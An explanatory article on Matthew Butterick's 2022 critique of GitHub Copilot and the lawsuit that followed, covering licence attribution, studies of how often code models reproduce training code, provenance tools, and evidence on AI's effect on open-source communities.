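# Matthew Butterick's 2022 writing against GitHub Copilot and the GitHub Copilot investigation

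## Who is Matthew Butterick, and how did he come to write against Copilot?

Matthew Butterick is an American typographer, programmer and lawyer who in 2022 published two texts against GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub, a subsidiary of Microsoft, hosts the work of many open-source developers, and the AI model behind Copilot was trained on that work. In June, Butterick argued in the essay *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me* (2022) that the tool breaks the licences under which programmers share their code. In October, he added on the web page *GitHub Copilot investigation* (2022) that Copilot would draw people away from open-source projects, and he asked readers to help with a possible lawsuit. He and a San Francisco law firm filed that suit on 3 November.

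### Open-source licences

Copyright covers a program much as it covers a novel, so people have no general right to copy code they find on a public website. An open-source licence grants that right, on conditions. The Open Source Initiative, which approves such licences, defines open-source software as software that anyone can freely access, use, change and share, including commercially. The most common condition is attribution, which means that anyone who passes the code on must keep the author's name and copyright notice with it.

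The MIT licence requires little more than that. A company may build MIT-licensed code into a product, sell it and keep its own source code secret, as long as it includes the notice with the copied code. Programmers call such licences permissive. The Open Source Initiative dislikes using the word as the opposite of copyleft, because it considers all open-source licences permissive, though some carry more conditions. But the usage is common, and Blue Oak Council's *The Blue Oak Guide to Copyleft* sorts licences this way.

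Copyleft is the condition that new works built on the code stay under the same terms. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is a widely used copyleft licence. Anyone who modifies a GPL program and distributes copies must license the whole modified version under the GPL, including the parts they wrote, and make the source code available. Most copyleft licences impose this duty only when copies are distributed to others.

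Butterick illustrated the difference with his own projects, which he publishes under the MIT licence. He cannot include GPL code in them because the MIT licence lets anyone make a closed product from the project, which the author of the GPL code never allowed. Butterick would be handing on "permissions I never had in the first place". MIT code can be used in a GPL project if the notice is kept. A programmer therefore has to know which licence a function came under before reusing it.

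### Copilot and Codex

GitHub opened a limited technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021 (GitHub, 2021). It released the tool to all developers on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month or $100 a year, with free access for students and maintainers of popular open-source projects. GitHub (2022) reported that more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview by then, and that Copilot was writing nearly 40 per cent of the code in files where it was switched on, in popular languages such as Python.

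Copilot was an extension for a code editor. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (2022), it sent the programmer's code and comments, along with context from neighbouring files, to GitHub's service, where a model generated a continuation. The model could suggest the rest of a line, a whole function or a set of tests. The programmer could accept, edit or ignore the suggestion.

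Butterick tried Copilot in JavaScript. He typed the name of a function for finding the *n*th prime number, and Copilot filled in the body. That code relied on a second function, not yet written, to check whether a number is prime, so he typed its name and Copilot filled that in too. Together the functions return the right answer, but slowly, because they test each candidate against every smaller number. Butterick compared the result to the work of a talented 12-year-old who had learned about JavaScript the day before. He conceded that people who used Copilot only to finish single lines would probably run into no licence violations worth worrying about. But he noted that all 14 examples on the product's web page showed it generating blocks of code.

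The model was Codex, from the AI company OpenAI. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* how they made the research version. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model, and trained it further on code collected in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories (folders holding a project's files and their history) on GitHub. They gathered 179 gigabytes of distinct Python files, then removed those that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. None of the filters they list sorted files by licence. Given one attempt at each of 164 short programming problems, the model solved 28.8 per cent.

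Copilot ran on a separate production version with a wider diet. OpenAI (2021) put its training data at "billions of lines of source code" from public sources, GitHub repositories among them, and called it proficient in more than a dozen languages. GitHub would not publish a list of the repositories. It did admit that the system had met a copy of the GPL more than 700,000 times in training, so there is little doubt that copyleft code went in. (OpenAI retired these models in March 2023 and in 2025 reused the name Codex for a coding agent, a different product from the one Butterick wrote about.)

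### From Red Hat to typography for lawyers

Butterick had worked with open-source software since 1998. After earning a degree in visual studies at Harvard and designing typefaces for a few years, he founded Atomic Vision, a web-design company in San Francisco. In 1999 he sold it to Red Hat, an open-source software company, where he stayed for two years. According to Bloomberg Law's profile *AI's Billion-Dollar Copyright Battle Starts With a Font Designer*, Microsoft was campaigning against open source at the time, arguing that software made from copied and remixed code would be full of intellectual-property violations. Steve Ballmer, a former head of Microsoft, called open source a "cancer".

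Butterick refers to that episode throughout the June essay. He admitted that his warning about Copilot resembled Microsoft's old warning about open source, and he thought it fair to raise the same concern about any technology that contains pieces of other people's work. He wrote that it had been unfair to open source because the field was fussy about licences, and that with Copilot, Microsoft had at last built what it had "falsely accused open source of being".

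Butterick left programming for law school at UCLA and graduated in 2007, shortly before a recession that made work scarce for young lawyers. A web page he had made about designing legal documents was more successful than his legal career, and it grew into the book *Typography for Lawyers*. Courts and law firms adopted Equity, one of his typefaces. He let his licence to practise law lapse.

Meanwhile he kept writing code. He contributed to Racket, a programming language in the Lisp family, wrote a book about making new languages with it, and built Pollen, a system for publishing books on the web, which he uses for his own. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, dates Pollen's GitHub repository to August 2013 and lists 1,189 stars (bookmarks from users who like a project), a respectable following for a niche tool. He had also released AI software that he uses in his work, and he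 wrote on the investigation site that he objected to Microsoft's choices with Copilot, not to AI-assisted coding tools in general. Bloomberg Law reports that Copilot's training material included his code.

### The critics before him

Objections to Copilot began with the preview. The Free Software Foundation, a nonprofit that has promoted free software since 1985, called the tool "unacceptable and unjust" and invited papers on it, due in August 2021. Bradley Kuhn, policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, wrote most of an essay for that deadline, by Kuhn's account in its preamble. The Conservancy, a charity that defends free-software licences, published its version on 3 February 2022.

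In that version, *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* (2022), Kuhn objected to GitHub's terms rather than to machine-written code itself. He imagined such code serving software freedom, with the models, their training data and their output all under copyleft. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, had publicly said that training on public data is fair use (the US rule that allows some copying without permission) and that the output belongs to whoever operates the tool. The Conservancy asked for legal authority for both statements and got none. It also asked why, if licences were no obstacle, Microsoft had not trained Copilot on the code of its own Office programs. Kuhn advised anyone who wanted to avoid infringing copyright not to use Copilot, and wrote that a full public release, which he expected within the year, would call for an urgent response.

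Two days after the release on 21 June, Drew DeVault, a free-software developer and the founder of a company that competes with GitHub, published *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* (2022). DeVault quoted the MIT and GPL terms at length, accused GitHub of disregarding them, and offered to keep the matter out of court if the company made changes. These included letting authors choose whether their code went into the model, telling users about licence duties, and removing copyleft code. Otherwise, DeVault was "certainly prepared to join a class action lawsuit".

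On 30 June the Conservancy called on all open-source developers to leave GitHub. In *Give Up GitHub*, Kuhn and Denver Gingerich (2022) explained that they had tolerated a year of unanswered questions while Copilot looked like a research prototype, but would not do so now that it was a paid product. GitHub had just told them it would not discuss the subject because talking seemed unlikely to change the Conservancy's position. The Conservancy ended its own use of GitHub and stopped accepting new member projects that had no long-term plan to leave it.

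Butterick published his essay between DeVault's post and the Conservancy's call. The essay is undated, but his later updates to it count the days since publication. The update announcing his investigation, on 17 October, is marked "114 days later", which dates the essay to 25 June 2022. That date fits the opening, which says Microsoft released Copilot "this week", and the first update, added six days later, which reports the Conservancy's call. He presented himself as a latecomer, agreeing in his first lines with critics who already saw the tool as mainly "an engine for violating open-source licenses". Weinberg (2022), a commentator who found the case convincing only in places, likewise saw the October site as building on Kuhn's analysis and Butterick's own earlier writing.

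### From the essay to the lawsuit

Butterick took up the Conservancy's call at once. In June 2018, when Microsoft announced that it would buy GitHub, he had written that he hoped all open-source maintainers would eventually move their projects elsewhere. His own move took about a month. He bought a subscription to Sourcehut, a smaller hosting service, but found that it would not work with the Racket package server, which Pollen depends on. He tried Codeberg next, and by late July he was running his own server with Gitea, the open-source software that Codeberg uses. Pollen's GitHub repository was last updated on 22 July and is now an archived copy. The private server needed more upkeep than he wanted, and in January 2025 he moved again, to GitLab, another company's hosting service.

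The essay had meanwhile reached Joseph Saveri, a class-action lawyer in San Francisco and typography enthusiast who had bought one of Butterick's typefaces and followed his blog for years. That summer he emailed to ask whether Butterick thought there might be a legal case. Kuhn had argued in February that only a court could settle the questions about Copilot, and DeVault had been ready to join a suit. After a series of phone calls with Saveri, Butterick had reactivated his law licence by September and had a firm willing to sue.

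On 17 October he launched the investigation site, which set out the case against Copilot and asked people with relevant information to get in touch. He now told readers that moving code off GitHub gave no protection, because if training on public code was fair use, Microsoft could train on code from anywhere on the internet. On 3 November, Butterick (2022) announced a class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI on behalf of possibly millions of GitHub users. A second, similar complaint followed on 10 November.

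Between June and October he also changed his mind about what was at stake. In the essay he wrote of Copilot, "I'm not worried about its effects on open source", because he expected organisations that make software to forbid the tool for fear of contaminating their products. He described the danger as mostly to Copilot's users and their employers. On the investigation site he quoted that sentence and said he had been "missing the bigger picture". He was still not worried about the short term, but he now thought Copilot could eventually deprive open-source communities of the people who keep them going, and he wanted a court to test its legality "before the damage to open source becomes irreparable". Eight months earlier, Kuhn had judged the harm neither imminent nor irreversible.

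## Does Copilot strip licences and attribution from open-source code?

In the June essay, Butterick wrote that Copilot was trained on licensed code but returns code with no author, notice or licence attached. GitHub advised users to take the same precautions as with any code they had not written themselves, including "IP scanning", which he took to mean checking for intellectual-property violations. But users could not see which projects a suggestion drew on, he argued, so they had nothing to check it against. He concluded that this checking was impossible, that any code from Copilot might contain a hidden violation, and that the only prudent policy was to reject the tool.

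The last step is the weakest, because programmers use code of uncertain origin all the time. Weinberg cited Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where programmers post snippets that rarely carry a proper licence and come with no guarantee. He thought that expecting legally cleared, working code from Copilot every time meant comparing it with an unrealistic status quo. A company deciding whether to ban the tool would therefore want to know how often and how much it copies.

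### The prime-number test

Butterick illustrated the missing information with his JavaScript session. Copilot's function for finding the *n*th prime starts a list with 2, tries each odd number from 3 upwards, adds the primes and stops when the list is long enough. Its helper function needs 7,917 divisions to confirm that 7,919, the thousandth prime, is prime. Stopping at the square root would reduce that to 87. The helper would also return 1 as prime, though the main function never tests 1. Butterick was harsher about a test that Microsoft showed in its marketing. The test checks ten numbers, all prime, so a function that returned "prime" for every number would pass.

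He then asked what licence covered the generated lines. It might be MIT, the GPL or something else, or there might be none, because the code was in the public domain or combined pieces whose licences conflict. Copilot gave him no way to tell. But the example is poor evidence of copying, because trial division is a textbook exercise and many programmers must have written nearly the same lines independently.

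Butterick's judgement of Copilot's code quality applies only to the 2022 product. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave 13 recent models written specifications for 186 software projects and asked them to build each from scratch. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed every hidden test on 67.7 per cent of the projects.

### Training and output

On the investigation site, Butterick separated the training of the system from its use. He wrote that anyone who uses open-source code must either meet the conditions of the licence or rely on an exception such as fair use. Complying would have required Microsoft and OpenAI to publish a great many attributions, and he saw none. He concluded that they must be relying on fair use, as Nat Friedman had said in public. No US court had directly decided whether fair use covered such training, and because judges weigh several factors in a fair-use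 case, a ruling in favour of one kind of training might not cover another.

Butterick also asked why Microsoft had given the Software Freedom Conservancy no legal authority for its position, and answered that none existed. Weinberg took this to imply that the fair-use claim was weak, and thought the implication unfair. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to save even strong arguments for court, and the investigation site was a sign that a lawsuit was coming. Courts had ruled both ways in earlier fair-use cases. Google had won when it scanned books to build a search tool, and again when it copied parts of a programming interface, while TVEyes had lost after recording television broadcasts so that customers could find clips. Weinberg is right that Microsoft's silence proves little, but Butterick's legal claim was more modest than his tone, since he allowed that a court might find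 some kinds of AI training fair.

Weinberg also relayed Franklin Graves's point that GitHub's terms of service might already give the company permission to use whatever people upload there. If so, GitHub could use that code without complying with its open-source licence or relying on fair use.

Butterick's argument about Copilot's output does not depend on how a court rules on training. A fair-use ruling would protect the companies that copied code to build the model, but publishing Copilot's suggestions is a separate act. If a programmer publishes a suggestion that reproduces somebody's function, Butterick argued, the licence on that function still applies. Friedman had compared Copilot to a compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, and whose output belongs to the person who ran it. Butterick rejected the comparison because a compiler only changes the form of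 the code it receives, whereas Copilot can add code written by someone else.

The claim that Copilot strips licences and attribution is the stronger half of Butterick's case, but it matters only when a suggestion reproduces protected code. Butterick wrote as if Copilot normally did this, calling it merely "a convenient alternative interface to a large corpus of open-source code". Weinberg thought Copilot usually assembled an answer from many repositories rather than pointing to a single one.

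### How often does it copy?

The investigation site's best example came from Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, who had complained on Twitter days earlier that Copilot was producing large chunks of his code without attribution or licence. According to DevClass, he typed the comment "sparse matrix transpose" into a C++ file, and the top suggestion closely matched a routine he had published, including the wording of its comments. (A sparse matrix is a table made up mostly of zeros, and transposing it swaps rows and columns.) His original is on GitHub under version 2.1 of the LGPL, a licence meant for software libraries that is less restrictive than the GPL. Another developer got similar results, so Copilot was not just picking up files on Davis's own computer. Butterick quoted a different prompt, which asked for the routine "in the style of Tim Davis". The prompt DevClass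 reported is better evidence because it does not name him.

Alex Graveley, the GitHub engineer who invented Copilot, answered that the two pieces of code were "similar, but different" and that the problem was tough. A member of the Copilot product team suggested that the routine, or something very similar, appeared many times in public repositories and that the model had learned it as a pattern. The team member said such repetition occurred in under 1 per cent of suggestions and recommended a filter that blocks any suggestion that matches more than 150 characters of public code.

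GitHub had introduced the filter in June, and Butterick did not discuss it in the essay. But Davis had already switched it on and got the same result. Graveley's reply suggests that the small differences that let GitHub deny exact copying may also have let the suggestion through the filter. A filter that compares text can ignore differences in spacing and still fail when a few names or lines have changed.

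Before Copilot went on sale, GitHub (2021) examined 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial with nearly 300 employees. An engineer found 473 that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training data, counting each name, bracket or symbol as a word. That is about six ordinary lines. Removing near-repeats left 185. The engineer then set aside 144 that were repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the usual way of doing a common task, and counted the other 41 as recitations. This works out to about one in 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks of one person's use. The 1 per cent in Copilot's published FAQ referred to matches of more than about 150 characters, which is a less strict measure.

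At a rate of one in 11,000, a company with 100 Python programmers would have seen about ten recitations a week. The true rate at release was probably lower, because Copilot recited mostly in nearly empty files, and after the trial GitHub stopped it from making suggestions until a file had some content. The engineer also found that all 41 passages appeared in at least ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. So Copilot was unlikely to recite code that nobody had reused, but more likely to recite code from a popular library like Davis's.

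Copilot has since replaced Codex with newer models from several companies, and researchers have tested similar models for the same fault. In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had 14 models complete functions and counted the results that were too close to existing open-source code to have plausibly been written independently. These made up between 0.88 and 2.01 per cent of the top models' results. The researchers also tested whether the models could name the right licence for the code they had copied, which is closer to Butterick's complaint. Most could not, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some ability to do so for copyleft code.

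Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses*, asked GPT-4 to write Java methods (functions) that already existed in popular copyleft projects. Given only a method's description and the first line that defines it, the model produced likely copies of 239 of 6,917 methods. When the prompt also included the rest of the class (the block of code containing the method), the number rose to 675. This seems to conflict with GitHub's finding that Copilot copies least when it has plenty of surrounding code to work from. The two results could both hold if the effect depends on whose code surrounds the method. A programmer's own code would make copying less likely, while a class that is already mostly copied would make the model more likely to reproduce the rest of the original. Accepting one copied suggestion may therefore make further copying more likely.

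Ding and colleagues found copying on a far larger scale in their 2026 whole-project test. They cut each model's code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens, or small units of code, and checked how many also occurred in the public project behind the task. The models had no internet access. More than half of Claude Fable 5's code overlapped with the original on 30 of the 186 tasks, and on one task the overlap reached 98 per cent. The overlap exceeded half on 25 tasks for Claude Opus 5 and 24 for Claude Opus 4.8, but on none for eight of the 13 models.

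These tasks involve rebuilding software that already exists, so they are weak evidence of how often a model copies in everyday work, and textual overlap does not by itself amount to infringement. But GPT-5.6 Sol completed 61.2 per cent of the projects without ever exceeding 15 per cent overlap, so a model evidently does not have to reproduce its training data at length to program well.

### A chain of custody for code

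Butterick thought Copilot might be fixable. He proposed keeping licence information attached to each chunk of code as it passed through the model, so that a user could see where every part of a suggestion came from and under what licence. The user could then ask for a prime-number function made only from MIT-licensed code. Butterick took the idea from the law of evidence, where a court cannot confirm that a document is authentic without a chain of custody, the record of where the document came from.

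Programmers who read the essay objected that a model contains no chunks to label. During training, a model like Codex predicts the next token in a file, compares it with the real one and slightly adjusts its internal numbers. It repeats this across millions of files, always adjusting the same set of numbers. To write a function, it uses those numbers and the programmer's text to calculate one likely token after another. It never opens a source file whose licence it could pass on, and nobody has a practical way to work out how much one file contributed to one line. Butterick had expected this objection and replied that the limits of today's systems might not last. But his critics were right about the mechanism, and a model of this kind cannot do what he described.

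Some of them also proposed training a separate model for each licence, so that a GPL project could use a GPL Copilot and everyone else an MIT one. That would help with copyleft, but the MIT licence requires attribution too, and an MIT model would be no better at naming its sources. Sorting code by licence is also difficult. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) cites Katzy and colleagues, who found licence inconsistencies in every training dataset they examined, even though the makers had chosen the repositories by licence. People often republish code under the wrong terms, and *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) relays a warning that this can contaminate a model trained only on permissive code. If somebody had copied Davis's routine into an MIT project, an MIT Copilot could have learned it from there.

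Another proposal was retrieval, in which the tool would look up relevant code in a database that records each item's licence, then use that code to write its suggestion. It could cite the code it had looked up, but not what the model had learned in training.

GitHub chose to search the model's output for matches to existing code rather than restrict what the model could generate. The engineer behind its 2021 study had recommended showing users any matches, so that they could credit the source or decide not to use the code. Copilot went on sale ten months later with only the filter that blocks matching suggestions. On 1 November 2022, two days before Butterick filed suit, GitHub promised in *Preview* (2022) that the tool would show references to matching code in 2023.

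Copilot's code-referencing feature was released to a first group of testers in August 2023 and later became generally available. It compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with an index of public code on GitHub, and shows the programmer where any match appears and under which licence. The list of matches does not show who wrote the code first, and GitHub (2023) acknowledged that matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences.

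The tool has other gaps. According to GitHub's documentation, it checks code completed in the editor only if the programmer accepts it unaltered. The index leaves out code hosted outside GitHub, and GitHub refreshes it every few months. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced that the feature had been extended to an agent that carries out programming tasks by itself in the background. The agent cannot block matching code, even for customers who have chosen to block it, and only records the match in a log.

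For exact matches, users now get much of the information that Butterick said they lacked, but for reworded code they do not. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) ran generated functions as well as comparing their text, and found memorised code that the text comparison missed. Some of that code may need no licence, because copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does.

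Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, built a search that can find copies even if their variables have been renamed. It picks the 100 most similar snippets from a large collection, then compares them with the generated code in detail. The search needs access to the training data, and they caution that a match does not prove that the model memorised the snippet. *CodeGenLink* (2025), an add-on for Copilot, searches the web for likely sources and their licences, so it does not need the training data, but a match still does not prove that the code came from that source.

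Butterick expected regulators to demand a record that connects inputs to outputs, probably in the EU first. In April 2023 he added to the essay that the EU was proposing to require transparency about training datasets. This would let authors find out whether their code was used for training, but not where it appeared in the output.

### The bans that did not come

In the essay, Butterick predicted that software organisations would forbid Copilot, partly for fear of contamination. He also warned that it sends what programmers type to Microsoft, which puts trade secrets at risk. He expected a few organisations to try it anyway, then quietly stop when someone found "a giant license violation". By August 2023, GitHub counted more than 27,000 organisations that had used Copilot. On 24 February 2026, Butterick conceded in an update that his prediction "has not come true".

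Butterick's forecast may have failed partly because GitHub offered its business customers an indemnity, meaning a promise to cover them if someone sued over the code. He wrote in 2022 that nobody could expect Microsoft to offer users a blanket indemnity, and GitHub's was conditional. It first applied when customers blocked suggestions that matched public code, and GitHub later extended it to customers who allowed matches and complied with the licences shown. Given the indemnity and a low rate of matches, a company's lawyers could reasonably decide that the risk was tolerable. The indemnity doesn't help programmers whose names are missing from the code, so the failed forecast weakens Butterick's view of corporate caution more than his complaint about attribution.

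He still considered the question open. In the same update he quoted Chris Lattner, a programming-language engineer, on a C compiler written by an AI. Lattner thought that two existing compilers, LLVM and GCC, were clearly in the training data and that the AI had in effect translated large parts of them. Lattner also asked where learning ends and copying begins.

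## Would Copilot draw people away from open-source projects?

On the investigation site, Butterick also predicted that programmers who got their code from Copilot would stop visiting the projects that had produced it. Those projects would lose feedback and contributions, and over time they would decline. Copilot would then have worse code to learn from, so its suggestions would get worse too. This argument does not depend on whether Copilot infringes anyone's copyright.

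### One function, two routes

Suppose a programmer needs to transpose a sparse matrix, the task in Tim Davis's complaint. Without an AI tool, she searches the web, finds a library, reads its documentation and installs it. Later the routine fails on an empty matrix. She checks the project's issue tracker, a public list of bugs and requests, finds no report of the fault, and files one. A maintainer, one of the developers who run the project, fixes it for everyone. Most users never report a bug, but a few later submit a fix of their own, and some of those end up helping to run the project.

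With the Copilot of 2022, a programmer types a comment describing the function she needs and accepts the suggestion. She may never learn that the code came from an open-source library. If it fails on an empty matrix, she fixes her own copy, but the bug remains in the library and the maintainers don't know that she used their code.

Butterick called this second route a "selfish interface" to open-source software, one that lets people say "just give me what I want!" and ignore whoever made it. He also called Copilot a walled garden, a service that keeps its users inside one company's product. In his view, programmers would spend their time there instead of in the projects' own repositories, issue trackers, mailing lists and discussion boards. As evidence, he noted that Microsoft was moving GitHub services, including Copilot, onto its Azure cloud platform, although it had promised to keep GitHub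 open. But where Microsoft runs its software is not evidence of whether programmers had stopped visiting projects.

He thought the loss would matter because open-source authors like him work unpaid, and much of their reward is the group of users, testers and contributors that forms around a project. He wrote that Copilot would make these authors like cows on a farm, except that cows get food and shelter. He predicted that the tool would become a substitute for open-source code everywhere, since moving code off GitHub would not keep it out of Copilot's training.

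Butterick said he could accept a Copilot that authors joined voluntarily, or one that paid them for their code. Either would address his complaint that Microsoft took the code without asking. But the programmer with the sparse matrix could still use Copilot instead of going to the library, though payment might make up for some of what the library's authors lost.

### Zero-sum thinking and air traffic

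David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called Butterick's argument "classic zero-sum thinking". He could not see how autocompleting a method would lead to the loss of communities. He thought half the benefit of using open-source software was a long relationship with other people who keep improving it, and that a one-off piece of code from Copilot did not undermine that. He was glad to have his own code used this way. He also asked why Butterick did not criticize other intermediaries, such as the networks that deliver JavaScript libraries to websites without anyone visiting the project's home page.

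In Butterick's text, Copilot differs from intermediaries such as delivery networks because its suggestions came without a name. A developer who uses a delivery network has chosen a library by name and knows where to go when it breaks. The charge of hoarding also fits Butterick poorly, because in the June essay he had opposed a licence that would forbid AI training, on the grounds that such limits on use had never been part of open source. He says less about the long-term relationship between a project and its users. A company that builds on a web framework needs years of updates and security fixes, which the 2022 tool's suggestions could not supply. Copilot could more plausibly replace small, self-contained functions, which probably had the smallest communities.

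Weinberg doubted that the visits had been happening before Copilot. He wrote that when he has a coding problem, he searches the web and lands on Stack Overflow or a blog post, almost never in a project's source code. He uses many libraries but lacks the skill to contribute to them, so Copilot would shift his deep interaction with open source "from zero to zero". He thought he was typical and cited Nadia Asparouhova, who found in her book *Working in Public* that one or a few developers usually do most of the work on a project, while most users are passive. She also thought many maintainers already had too much contact with outsiders, and she compared handling their stream of brief interactions to "directing air traffic".

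Butterick could reply that even a rare contributor usually starts as a user. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers call this the onion model, in which people move inward from passive user to active user, then to occasional contributor and core developer. Butterick had something similar in mind when he described open source as constantly renewed by fresh minds. But he didn't estimate how many users become contributors or how many Copilot would draw away, and he didn't consider that maintainers might want fewer visitors. Weinberg conceded that a much better Copilot might do the damage Butterick feared, but he found it hard to guess what else would have changed by then.

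### Fewer visits

Later AI tools again changed how programmers come to use open-source libraries. A coding agent can choose and install a library for a programmer, so the project can gain a user without her visiting it.

Something like this happened to Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a 2026 paper by the economists Koren, Békés and colleagues, reports that Tailwind's weekly downloads kept rising while the number of questions about it on Stack Overflow fell. Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, reported that traffic to its documentation was down about 40 per cent from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80 per cent. The paper also cites a study which found that ChatGPT reduced activity across Stack Overflow by about 25 per cent within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT.

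Butterick was broadly right that people would get code without visiting its source, but the evidence comes from chatbots and later tools, not from the Copilot he was writing about. Tailwind is a striking example, but it is a single case. Weinberg was right about Stack Overflow, which AI replaced for many questions. Stack Overflow doesn't belong to any open-source project, though, so its decline is only partly a loss to open-source projects.

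### More contributions

People usually contribute code on GitHub through pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can merge into the project or reject. Three studies of Copilot's first 18 months found that pull requests became more common, whereas they should have become rarer if Butterick was right.

Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, had the best data, because GitHub told them what proportion of each project's developers used Copilot each month. They compared 4,491 projects where developers used Copilot with 3,146 where nobody did, from January 2021 to December 2022. After developers began using Copilot, the number of merged pull requests rose by 5.9 per cent and the number of people whose code was merged rose by 3.4 per cent. Each merged request also received 6.5 per cent more comments, but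 merging took 8 per cent longer.

GitHub at first supported Copilot in Python but not in R, another language popular for data analysis. Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, used that difference to compare 1,187 Python packages with the same number of similar R packages. Commits (saved changes to the code) rose by 37 per cent in the Python packages relative to the R ones, and their other methods gave estimates between 28 and 40 per cent. Maintenance and small refinements grew more than new features.

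The third study, *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. It examined 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft from July 2020 to July 2022, again comparing languages that Copilot supported with others. Pull requests rose by about 4 per cent, but they needed 2.4 per cent more rework after submission. Among 1,699 contributors, the least active quarter made 43.5 per cent more commits, while the most active quarter made 19 per cent fewer and reviewed 6.5 per cent more pull requests.

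Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot shifted experienced developers from writing code to reviewing other people's. That is hard to accept as the full explanation, because they estimate that each core developer made 164 fewer commits a year but reviewed only about ten more pull requests, which can hardly take up that much time. Xu and colleagues also could not see who used Copilot. Song and colleagues, who had usage data for each project, found that core developers' contributions grew more than other people's.

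All three studies count people who did contribute, mostly to active projects, so they miss programmers who never started contributing. Their data also end in 2022, and Butterick had said he was not worried about the short term. Still, the studies contradict the idea that Copilot began drawing people away from projects as soon as it appeared.

Evidence from later years points to a rise in contributions. Afroz and colleagues used data from 2023 and 2024 to forecast pull requests to 294 popular projects in 2025. The projects received 6.8 per cent more than forecast, or about 520 extra a week. One-time contributors sent more pull requests than expected, but maintainers merged them at a rate 18 per cent below forecast.

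Issues, which include the bug reports Butterick expected to dwindle, were 8.1 per cent below forecast. The fall matches his prediction, but something else may have caused it, because the method also detected a change in issues when the researchers tested it on 2024. The fall came from regular contributors, whose issues were 12.4 per cent below forecast. Issues from one-time contributors showed no significant change, although his argument implies that casual users would leave first.

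Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, found a similar shift in 608 projects whose developers had saved their conversations with AI tools. After the first recorded conversation, issues fell from 29.6 to 19.2 per cent of newly opened items, with pull requests making up the rest. Activity showed no lasting rise, and discussion did not broaden. But the typical project had only one contributor, so it had little community to lose.

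### What maintainers received

In their own accounts from 2025 and early 2026, maintainers mostly complained about too much contact. They used "slop" for contributions that looked plausible but turned out to be wrong or useless. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying people for finding security flaws. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability had dropped from about one in six to below 5 per cent.

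The reports then got better. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) write in *Copilot or Culprit?* that about 16 per cent of curl's reports were valid by April, roughly the old rate, and that by October its maintainer was describing the problem as "high volume, high quality". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, noticed a similar change from low-quality AI submissions to "real reports".

Liu and colleagues also used AI models to classify 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects, and people checked the cases where the models disagreed. Reports that showed signs of AI involvement grew from 0.7 per cent of the total in 2024 to 8.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and an increasing share of them proved valid. The true proportion of reports involving AI is probably higher, since people do not always mention that they used it.

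So Asparouhova's air traffic comparison was a better guide to the next four years than Butterick's prediction of empty discussion boards. But Butterick had valued feedback partly for the contact with people it brought, and some maintainers now make a similar point. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor of new contributors who used to enjoy reviewing beginners' mistakes, because they showed a genuine effort to learn, but who now felt that reviewing was "free work for robots". Another, who asked "am I supposed to bond with Claude or Gemini?", could no longer tell from a submission what its author had found confusing.

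### A model of decline

On 27 January 2026, Butterick updated the June essay to cite *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a paper released four days earlier. Vibe coding means telling an AI tool what a program should do and letting it write the code. He said the paper was consistent with the "expectations and experience" of many open-source programmers. Its main result comes from a mathematical model, and the paper does not measure any decline in the number or quality of open-source projects.

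In the model, a developer pays to build software, finds out how good it is, and releases it as open source if the expected reward covers the cost of sharing it. The reward depends on the number of users and includes reputation and job offers as well as money. Users choose a package and decide whether to use it directly or through an AI tool. AI reduces the cost of building new software, which encourages developers. But Koren and colleagues assume that only direct users bring any reward, so if a share *v* of users goes through AI, the average reward per user falls to 1 − *v* times its former level.

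The number of shared packages then falls in the same proportion, so if 70 per cent of use goes through AI, 70 per cent of the packages disappear. Building software becomes about 12 per cent cheaper, but that saving could offset only about an 11 per cent fall in reward. Under the paper's formulas and preferred values, average quality also falls by about 5 per cent, and the benefit to users falls by about 36 per cent, even after counting the convenience of AI.

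Most of this follows from the assumption about rewards. In another version of the model, developers build with AI while users still come to the project directly. More developers then start projects, average quality rises, and the number of shared packages stays the same. The assumption about rewards fits Tailwind and a volunteer like Butterick, who works for the companionship of his users. It fits less well where an employer pays the maintainers, and the paper cites an estimate that organisations put $7.7 billion a year into open source, mostly through their employees' work. The paper also takes its figure for how readily users switch between packages from a study of video games.

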